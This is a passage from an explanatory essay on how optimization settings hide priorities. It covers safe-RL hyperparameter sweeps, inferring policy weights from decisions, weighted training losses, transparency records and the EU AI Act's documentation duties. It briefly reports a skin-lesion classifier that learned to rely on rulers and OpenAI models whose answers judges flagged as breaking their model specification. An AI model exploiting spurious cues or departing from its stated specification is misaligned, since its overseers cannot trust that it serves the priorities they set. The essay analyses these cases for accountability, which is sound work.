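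For four of the methods, changing a safety-specific setting altered reward by a factor of at most about 2.5. Some shared settings had much larger effects. The clipping range, for example, limits how much an update can change the policy. For three methods on the pushing task, reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward from 25–34 to 81–82, with the cost still close to 25. Another shared setting rewards the policy for varying its actions. Raising it from 0 to 0.02 increased the reward of PPOLag, a standard multiplier method, from 4.7 to 70.1 on the same task.

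These changes had almost no downside, but they affect any estimate of how much reward is lost by enforcing a safety limit. In the main comparison, which used the default clipping range, PPOLag earned 26.6 on the pushing task, while PPO earned 64.5 by ignoring the limit. With the smaller clipping range, PPOLag earned 81.2 within the limit, more than PPO had earned without one. Much of the gap in the main comparison therefore came from poor tuning, though a developer who saw only that gap might have relaxed the limit. PPO might also do better with the smaller range, so the actual loss remains unknown.

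Shared settings can also shift the balance directly. P3O is a method that raises its penalty while the cost is over the limit. On the reaching task, cutting its ordinary learning rate to a fifth of the default roughly doubled the reward, from 28.9 to 61.0, and raised the cost from 32.2 to 49.8, twice the limit. An auditor who examined only the settings labelled as safety settings would miss this. (Doubling the learning rate gave more reward than either, at a cost of 22.3, so nobody needs to choose between the first two results.)

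The most extreme case was a fifth method, PPOSauté, which shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains. Its budget discount setting controls how heavily costs later in an episode count against the budget. The default is the discount that training applies to future rewards.

| Budget discount | Goal task: reward | Cost | Pushing task: reward | Cost | Reaching task: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
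| 0.95 | 36.9 | 99.8 | 54.7 | 84.5 | 194.4 | 102.2 |
| 0.99 (default) | 34.6 | 93.6 | 16.6 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 12.1 |
| 0.999 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −5.1 | 4.0 | 34.4 | 11.4 |

The stated limit is 25 in every row. At 0.95, the results on the goal task are almost the same as PPO's reward of 36.6 and cost of 100.4. At 0.999, the robot obeys the limit but achieves nothing on the first two tasks. Someone who read only the cost limit in the configuration would think all three versions had the same priority.

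Each result in these sweeps averages only three runs, a serious weakness. With its default settings, P3O scored 31.4 on the reaching task in the sweep but 98.6 in the main comparison, which used ten runs. Excluding PPOSauté, the largest effect of a safety-specific setting was also for P3O on that task, where the score rose from 31.4 to 76.5. That increase may be mostly chance. The effect of the clipping range is more credible because it appeared in three methods and on more than one task.

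A sweep of this kind also misses settings that matter only in combination. In the caution example, doubling the step size changes nothing in a long run but shifts the balance in a run of three steps. An auditor who varied the step size only in a long run would conclude that it doesn't affect the balance, which is false for short runs.

### Inferring weights from decisions already made

Economists can infer priorities from decisions without seeing the procedure behind them. Suppose a clinic has one place left and gives it to a patient who would gain two years of healthy life instead of one who would gain six. If the clinic knew this and cared only about healthy years, it must have given each of the chosen patient's years at least three times as much weight as each of the other's. One decision gives only a bound like this, but thousands can narrow the range of possible weights.

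Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, turn this idea into a two-step method. They write the value of helping household i as

wᵢ × (b₁Δᵢ₁ + b₂Δᵢ₂ + … + a).

Each Δ is the effect of the help on one outcome, such as consumption or health, and each b is the value the policy puts on that outcome. The constant a is the value of helping regardless of any measured effect. The welfare weight wᵢ depends on characteristics such as income. The first step is to estimate the effects, preferably from a randomized trial. The second is to find the w, b and a that make the policy's actual ranking of households most probable. For two households, the probability formula is the Bradley-Terry model, with the value of helping each household in place of a reward score.

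The method works only if some characteristic changes how much a household benefits without changing the weight the policy gives that household. Otherwise, favouritism alone could explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues use the household's detailed age and sex composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, as this characteristic.

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a programme that began paying cash to poor households in Mexico in 1997. The government had randomly chosen 320 villages to start early and 186 to wait, so the researchers could estimate who gained most. The programme's poverty score ranked indigenous households much higher than others with similar income, size and education. Indigenous households also gained much more from the money, so their higher ranking need not reflect a preference for them. After accounting for these larger gains, the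 researchers estimate that the policy gave indigenous households about 16% less weight than other households, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 20% less. The policy did give extra weight to poorer, larger and less educated households.

The method can also compare a policy with public opinion. In a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents, the typical respondent gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others, and respondents valued children's health more than the policy implied. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a general-audience account of the research, calls the result a "value audit" and notes that civil society groups could run one without the policymakers' permission.

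Public finance has an older version of the same idea, called the inverse optimum. It starts from an existing tax schedule and finds the weights that would make that schedule optimal. Hendren (2014), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, calculates what it costs the US government to make people at each income level one dollar better off. The cost differs from a dollar because people change how much they earn when taxes change. Using tax returns from 2012, Hendren estimates it at about $1.15 for people with low incomes and $0.65 for people with high incomes. If the schedule is optimal, a dollar of government money must produce the same benefit at every income level, so a dollar in a poor person's hands must count 1.15/0.65, or about 1.77, times as much as one in a rich person's. Like a multiplier, this ratio is a marginal rate of tradeoff, and it describes the legislators'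 actual values only if they understood the costs and chose the schedule accordingly.

The fair classification method that gives each group its own cutoff could, for a given tolerance on the gap, produce cutoffs of about 53% for a large group and 25% for a small one. Like the cutoff for diseased cells, these imply how much benefit a correct approval brings relative to the harm of a wrong one: about 0.9 times the harm in the large group and 3 times in the small one. The implied relative value of a correct approval is therefore more than three times as high in the small group, although the user chose only the tolerance. This calculation requires accurate probabilities for both groups. If the model underestimates the small group's chances, part of the difference in cutoffs corrects that error and doesn't reflect a preference.

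### When the explicit weight is a poor guide

Measuring a method's implied priorities may still be necessary when a developer has written the weight into the code. In GDPO's experiments, large changes to the weight on length had little effect. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained neural networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The usual approach is to put this ratio into the training loss. Their alternative was to train without weights and adjust the predicted probabilities afterwards.

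The adjustment for two classes is simple. If the unweighted model gives pneumonia a probability of q, the adjusted prediction is

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

They judged both approaches by the weighted loss, which ought to favour the model that trained on it. But across five runs, that model had a higher average loss (0.805) than the model adjusted afterwards (0.749). The adjusted model was also better on average for three other lung and heart conditions and in two tests on photographs of everyday objects.

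Autor and colleagues explain that a loss function determines both which errors a model tends to make and how much its loss falls when it learns to tell cases apart. A weight of 99 sets the first correctly but can reduce the second. By the formula above, a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia gets a prediction of 92%, and one with a 50% chance gets 99%. Confusing these two patients adds little to the loss, so training puts less pressure on the model to distinguish them.

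The effect on actual diagnoses was smaller. Average performance on the yes-or-no decisions, scored with the same 99-to-1 weights, rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and didn't change for two of the other conditions. Autor and colleagues also note that weighted training might do better where the early stages of learning are very easy. Their results show that a developer can state the right priority and still get a model that serves it worse than another available model does, though they don't show that the weighted model is biased toward the wrong errors. Finding out how well a system serves a priority therefore requires measuring the errors it makes.

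### Objectives that nobody measured

In the CRAX pushing task, the cost counts only the robot's own contact with hazards, and the block can pass through them freely. If the block stood for a hospital bed with a patient in it, the robot could push the patient through every hazard without adding to the cost. Neither a multiplier nor a sweep would measure this harm, because the log doesn't record the block's contact with hazards.

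Inferring priorities from decisions has the same gap. Björkegren and colleagues state that their method treats effects on unmeasured outcomes as either zero or of no value to the policy. A missing outcome can also distort the other estimates. When they left out consumption, the results came close to the raw ranking, and the apparent preference for indigenous households returned. An auditor without consumption data would have reported favouritism, with no sign in the results that an outcome was missing.

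## Disclosure and accountability for hidden priorities

If a nurse heard that a hospital was training its bed-moving robots on the CRAX pushing task, she would probably object that the cost function ignores the patient, but only if somebody had told her what it measures. Similarly, if a bank refuses someone a loan and tells her only that its model rated her as too risky, she can dispute the data about her. To dispute the cutoff as well, she needs to know that the bank chose it and that another reasonable cutoff would have let her through.

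Disclosure also helps assign responsibility. Laufer and colleagues describe a shirt company that optimizes for cheap cloth and ends up with a supplier whose factory is dangerous. The designers either knew about the factory and deliberately left its workers out of the formula, or didn't know and were careless. The formula is the same in both cases, so determining which happened requires evidence about the designers.

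### Six neglected problems

Laufer and colleagues list six problems that people who use optimization tend to neglect. Four of them concern how a designer sets up and measures the problem:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Misspecified values | A city requires low-rent flats in a new tower, and the builder includes the bare minimum |
| Poorly drawn decision boundaries | A transit authority fixes its carpool lanes first and its tolls afterwards, though each affects the other |
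| Neglect of other people's goals | A board with no union members puts dividends before pay |
| Mismeasurement | A health programme uses predicted spending to find the patients who most need care |

The tower shows a weakness of limits. A limit gives no reason to do better than it requires, so the optimal solution tends to just meet it. If a city hires a private bus company, the company will maximize profit while providing the minimum access in its contract. A public agency could instead maximize access within a budget. Both arrangements involve money and access, but they may serve poor neighbourhoods very differently.

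The fifth problem arises when the original task is too hard to solve. A relaxation replaces that task with an easier one that permits every option the original did, and usually more. Dai and colleagues did this when they replaced Safe RLHF's limit on every answer with a limit on the average. If both limits are zero, every model that meets the limit on every answer also meets the limit on the average, but many models meet only the limit on the average. Dai and colleagues explained this change, so readers can judge it. A company that made the same change without disclosing it and then called its model "optimally safe" would be misleading its customers.

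Some substitutes don't meet the definition of a relaxation. One example is measuring a fairness gap with average predicted probabilities instead of approval rates. Suppose a model gives everyone in one group a probability of 90% and everyone in another group 60%. With a cutoff of 50%, it approves them all, so the gap in approval rates is zero. But the gap in average probabilities is 30 points, so the substitute would rule this model out.

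An approximation algorithm keeps the original task but accepts a solution that is nearly the best. Ideally, it guarantees a result within some factor of the optimum. Suppose the best plan for a network of clinics has patients travelling 1,000 hours a week in total, and an algorithm guarantees a plan within 10% of that. The extra 100 hours could all fall on 50 people in one village, at two hours each, without breaking the guarantee. Laufer and colleagues object when people give no guarantee or rely on one proved for a different kind of problem. A guarantee for convex problems doesn't automatically apply to a deep neural network. They add that published research usually states its guarantees carefully, and that these faults are more common in private companies that want a product quickly.

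The last problem is treating "optimal" as if it meant "justified". Replacing "minimize" with "maximize" in a formula makes the worst outcome optimal. Any decision is optimal given a suitable objective and a narrow enough set of options. In the caution example, a company could choose x = 0.2 because its customers dislike refusals, then announce that it had optimized the system with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness. The calculation would be correct, but the weight wouldn't be the reason for the decision.

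### What to be transparent about

Philosophers distinguish several kinds of transparency about value-laden choices. Epistemic transparency means disclosing the evidence for a choice and how uncertain that evidence is. Retrospective value transparency means disclosing which values motivated or influenced the people who made the choice. Prospective value transparency means disclosing how the choice is likely to affect things people care about, and which values would justify it.

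If a developer who uses CRPO raises its tolerance, epistemic transparency would require her to report how she estimated the risk and how far off the estimate might be. For retrospective transparency, she might say that she wanted a shorter training run. For prospective transparency, she would have to tell users how much riskier and how much more helpful the system had become, which neither of the other disclosures would cover.

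In practice, epistemic transparency can't leave every value judgment to the people affected, because experts would have to set out all the options and there are too many. Ten settings with three reasonable values each give 59,049 combinations. Many readers would also struggle with the technical terms, and some of what experts know is habit and skill that they can't easily put into words.

Asking designers about their motives works well for choices they thought about. If a company trains a hiring system to predict sales figures, its designers can probably explain why they chose that measure of a good employee. The method fails when they didn't foresee the effect. One system for classifying skin lesions learned to look for rulers, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions with a ruler beside them. Its designers had no motive for this, so even an honest account of their aims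 wouldn't have revealed it, and somebody had to examine what the system did. Prospective transparency has a similar limit, since an effect has to be noticed before anyone can disclose it, and a slight shift in priorities is harder to notice than a reliance on rulers.

### Inspecting algorithms and inspecting people

There is a good case that algorithms make tradeoffs easier to inspect than human decisions do. A loan officer may sincerely give a reason that had no influence on her decision, and nobody can rerun her judgment with one detail of the application changed. An auditor can do that thousands of times with a model. Training a model also requires a numerical objective, so officials who would rather stay vague about their goals have to commit to one.

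Laufer and colleagues cite a supporting case, in which Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program used to allocate health services to about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers could see the program's inputs, outputs and objective, which was to predict each patient's future health costs instead of health needs. Black patients have historically had less access to care, so the program recommended too few of them for extra help. Seeing the objective helped the researchers find the cause. A hospital can also change an objective more easily than it can change the habits of thousands of doctors.

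However, Obermeyer and colleagues described their access to the objective as unusual. Even with such access, an auditor may not find the priority in the objective. With MGDA, for example, the balance also depends on the starting model, which isn't part of the objective. Algorithms are easier to inspect only if developers keep the right records and let someone see them.

### Reward reports and design records

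*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers keep updating for as long as a system is in use. Its six parts cover basic details, the system's goals, its relations with the people and institutions around it, its engineering, its evaluation and its maintenance.

Several of the questions would reveal hidden priorities. Developers have to say whether they scaled several reward terms into one total and how they chose the scaling. They also report which other algorithms they tried, and any "engineering tricks" with a surprisingly strong effect, such as normalization or the choice of starting model. They state where the required safety standards come from and whether users can contest a decision. Developers must also list any measure they used for tuning, which should include the one they used to choose a checkpoint, although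 no question mentions the stopping rule by name.

Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog, which records each change and the reason for it, the main difference between their report and other documentation. The report also names events that trigger a review, such as a safety measure crossing a set limit or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit. Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and designed to improve through user feedback. The example raises questions such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public use. A developer can't answer these by describing the model, because they concern who has authority over it.

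Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, suggest a shorter record of eight questions, covering the goal, the training data, how to represent the data, the type of model, the optimization objective, the learning algorithm, the form of the output and the evaluation. Developers write down in advance what they expect and why, much as scientists preregister experiments. This would make it harder to invent a weight after the fact and would let others test the expectations. For example, many researchers assumed that certain image-recognition networks worked by recognizing shapes, until experiments showed that they relied heavily on texture.

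Their treatment of the learning algorithm is less convincing. They write that it implies no behaviour of its own and that developers should judge it by efficiency and effectiveness, though they accept that two algorithms can produce models that perform differently. For methods such as MGDA and CRPO, this would overlook how much of the priority among objectives the algorithm itself sets. It would be better to ask what the algorithm does when objectives conflict and when training ends before the conflict is resolved.

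### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some documentation for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the Act's *Annex IV*, providers, the companies responsible for these systems, must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and what the system is designed to optimize for. They must also record any tradeoffs in the technical solutions they adopted to comply with the section of the Act that covers matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

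The duty to record tradeoffs therefore covers a provider that gives up some accuracy to make a system more robust, because accuracy and robustness are both requirements of that section, but it doesn't clearly cover a choice between two fairness criteria or between helpfulness and caution. The duty to explain key design choices could cover these choices, but a provider that never thought about its stopping rule is unlikely to list it as key. Annex IV also doesn't expressly require providers to describe the alternatives they rejected or what the effects would have been.

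Other parts of the annex come closer to prospective transparency by requiring providers to report accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes and potentially discriminatory impacts. The people responsible must also date and sign the test reports, which makes it easier to establish later who knew what.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Most systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Smaller companies may provide the information on a simplified form.

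The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the technical standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so it is still unclear how much detail will be enough.

The documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify products, not for the public. Public authorities that protect fundamental rights can also request it when they need it for their work. Someone who is refused a loan has no right under these provisions to read it. She could complain to an equality body, which might obtain the documentation, but she would first need a reason to suspect that a design choice had affected her.

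### Behaviour documents and a stress test

Language model developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document a model specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) described it as the only detailed one then available to the public. They tested the 2025 version and models that have since been superseded.

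Researchers took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models expressed in conversations and used language models to write requests in which two of these values conflict. One request asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50%, with no caveats. The researchers collected answers from twelve models and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. A request counted as high-disagreement if the standard deviation of the scores for either value was at least 1.5, as when six answers score 5 and six score 2. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

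Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Three language models from different companies acted as judges, and the majority decided whether each answer complied:

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one of the five answers flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

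Among requests of the third kind, the judges flagged all five answers 9.7% of the time where disagreement was highest and 0.7% of the time where it was lowest.

The specification's principles sometimes seem to conflict. One required models to assume that users have good intentions, while others restricted dangerous content. When a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, either answering or refusing broke a principle. Other principles left a lot to judgment. Two models gave opposite advice about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, and the judges found that neither had taken "an objective point of view". The specification also didn't rank acceptable answers. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, and all of them complied with the specification whether or not they suggested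 other ways to stay safe.

The percentages are less reliable than these examples. The judges agreed only 68% to 77% of the time, and "flagged" includes answers whose compliance they found ambiguous. Counting every answer flagged by at least one judge would raise the 9.7% figure to 49.4%. Five flagged answers could also mean that OpenAI had trained all five models badly on a clear rule. The requests were designed to create conflicts, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter them.

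The disagreement among OpenAI's own models is more informative, because OpenAI trained all of them to follow the same specification. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues still had 26,295 requests on which these models diverged strongly. Much of the balance between priorities must therefore come from something other than the specification, such as the training data, the size of the model or the training settings. A rule that a model should be helpful within safe limits is compatible with many values of β, many cost limits and many stopping points. Finding out which priority a model has requires test results as well as the specification.

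### Four objections

Documentation takes time and money. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already asks too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real". The European Union concedes in the preamble to those changes that the burden has been heavier than expected, and partly blames the late standards. How strong this objection is depends on what developers have to disclose. Testing three alternative limits with five random seeds each takes 15 extra training runs, which few companies could afford for a large language model. But most developers already try several settings and discard the results. Keeping those results in a table takes little time or money. Such a table would have preserved the 80 combinations of settings that the search by Cruz and colleagues threw away.

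Companies may also want to protect trade secrets. Disclosing a limit and its measured effects reveals much less than disclosing the code or the training data, though a competitor could still learn something. EU law deals with this mainly by restricting who sees the file. The EU's AI Office must take confidential information into account when it publishes decisions against companies. These rules protect companies well, but people affected by a system then have to rely on an authority to object for them.

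Publishing a threshold creates a serious risk of gaming only in some cases. Fraudsters who know the exact formula behind a bank's fraud score can adjust their applications to pass, but no applicant can get a loan by knowing how large a gap in approvals the bank tolerates between groups. Where the exact value would help an attacker, a developer could give it to a regulator and publish only the error rates. Developers can also game disclosure by tuning a system to do well on the measures they have to report. Reporting several measures, including some chosen by outsiders, makes this harder.

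The remaining objection is that nobody will understand or use the information, which is fair if disclosure means a configuration file with 200 settings. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, recommend giving different groups different forms of information, based on what they need to find out and already know. An engineer may want the multiplier's learning rate, while a loan applicant would find it more useful to know that the bank refuses 100 of every 1,000 people who would have repaid, and that another cutoff would have reduced this to 60. Yurrita and colleagues also want these groups to help settle conflicts between values, since technical staff often have trouble recognizing ethical issues. Even an applicant who understands the figures can do little with them without some way to influence the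 decision.

### A sample disclosure

An imaginary company uses robots to carry goods through a warehouse where people also work. It trained them with a limit on near misses, and could disclose that limit as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | At most 2 near misses per 1,000 trips, averaged over all trips |
| What counts | A robot passes within half a metre of a person at more than 1 metre per second |
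| What doesn't count | Near misses involving a trolley that the robot is pushing |
| Reason | This was the strictest limit tested at which each robot still made 35 trips an hour, the company's minimum |
| Alternatives tried | Limits of 1 and 5, with five training runs for each limit |
| Choice of final version | Of the saved versions within the limit, the company kept the one with the most trips per hour |
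| Who may change it | The site safety committee, half of whose members are elected by warehouse staff |
| What triggers a review | A request from any worker, or more than 2.5 near misses per 1,000 trips in any month |

The effects of the alternatives, with the range across the five runs in brackets, were:

| Limit | Near misses per 1,000 trips | Trips per robot per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.2) | 30 |
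| 2 | 1.9 (1.6 to 2.3) | 36 |
| 5 | 4.9 (4.1 to 5.6) | 42 |

A worker who reads this can see that a limit of 1 was workable, and that the company rejected it because each robot would have made 30 trips an hour, fewer than the required 35. She can ask the committee who set that minimum. She can also point out that six robots under the stricter limit would make as many trips as five do now, with about half the near misses.
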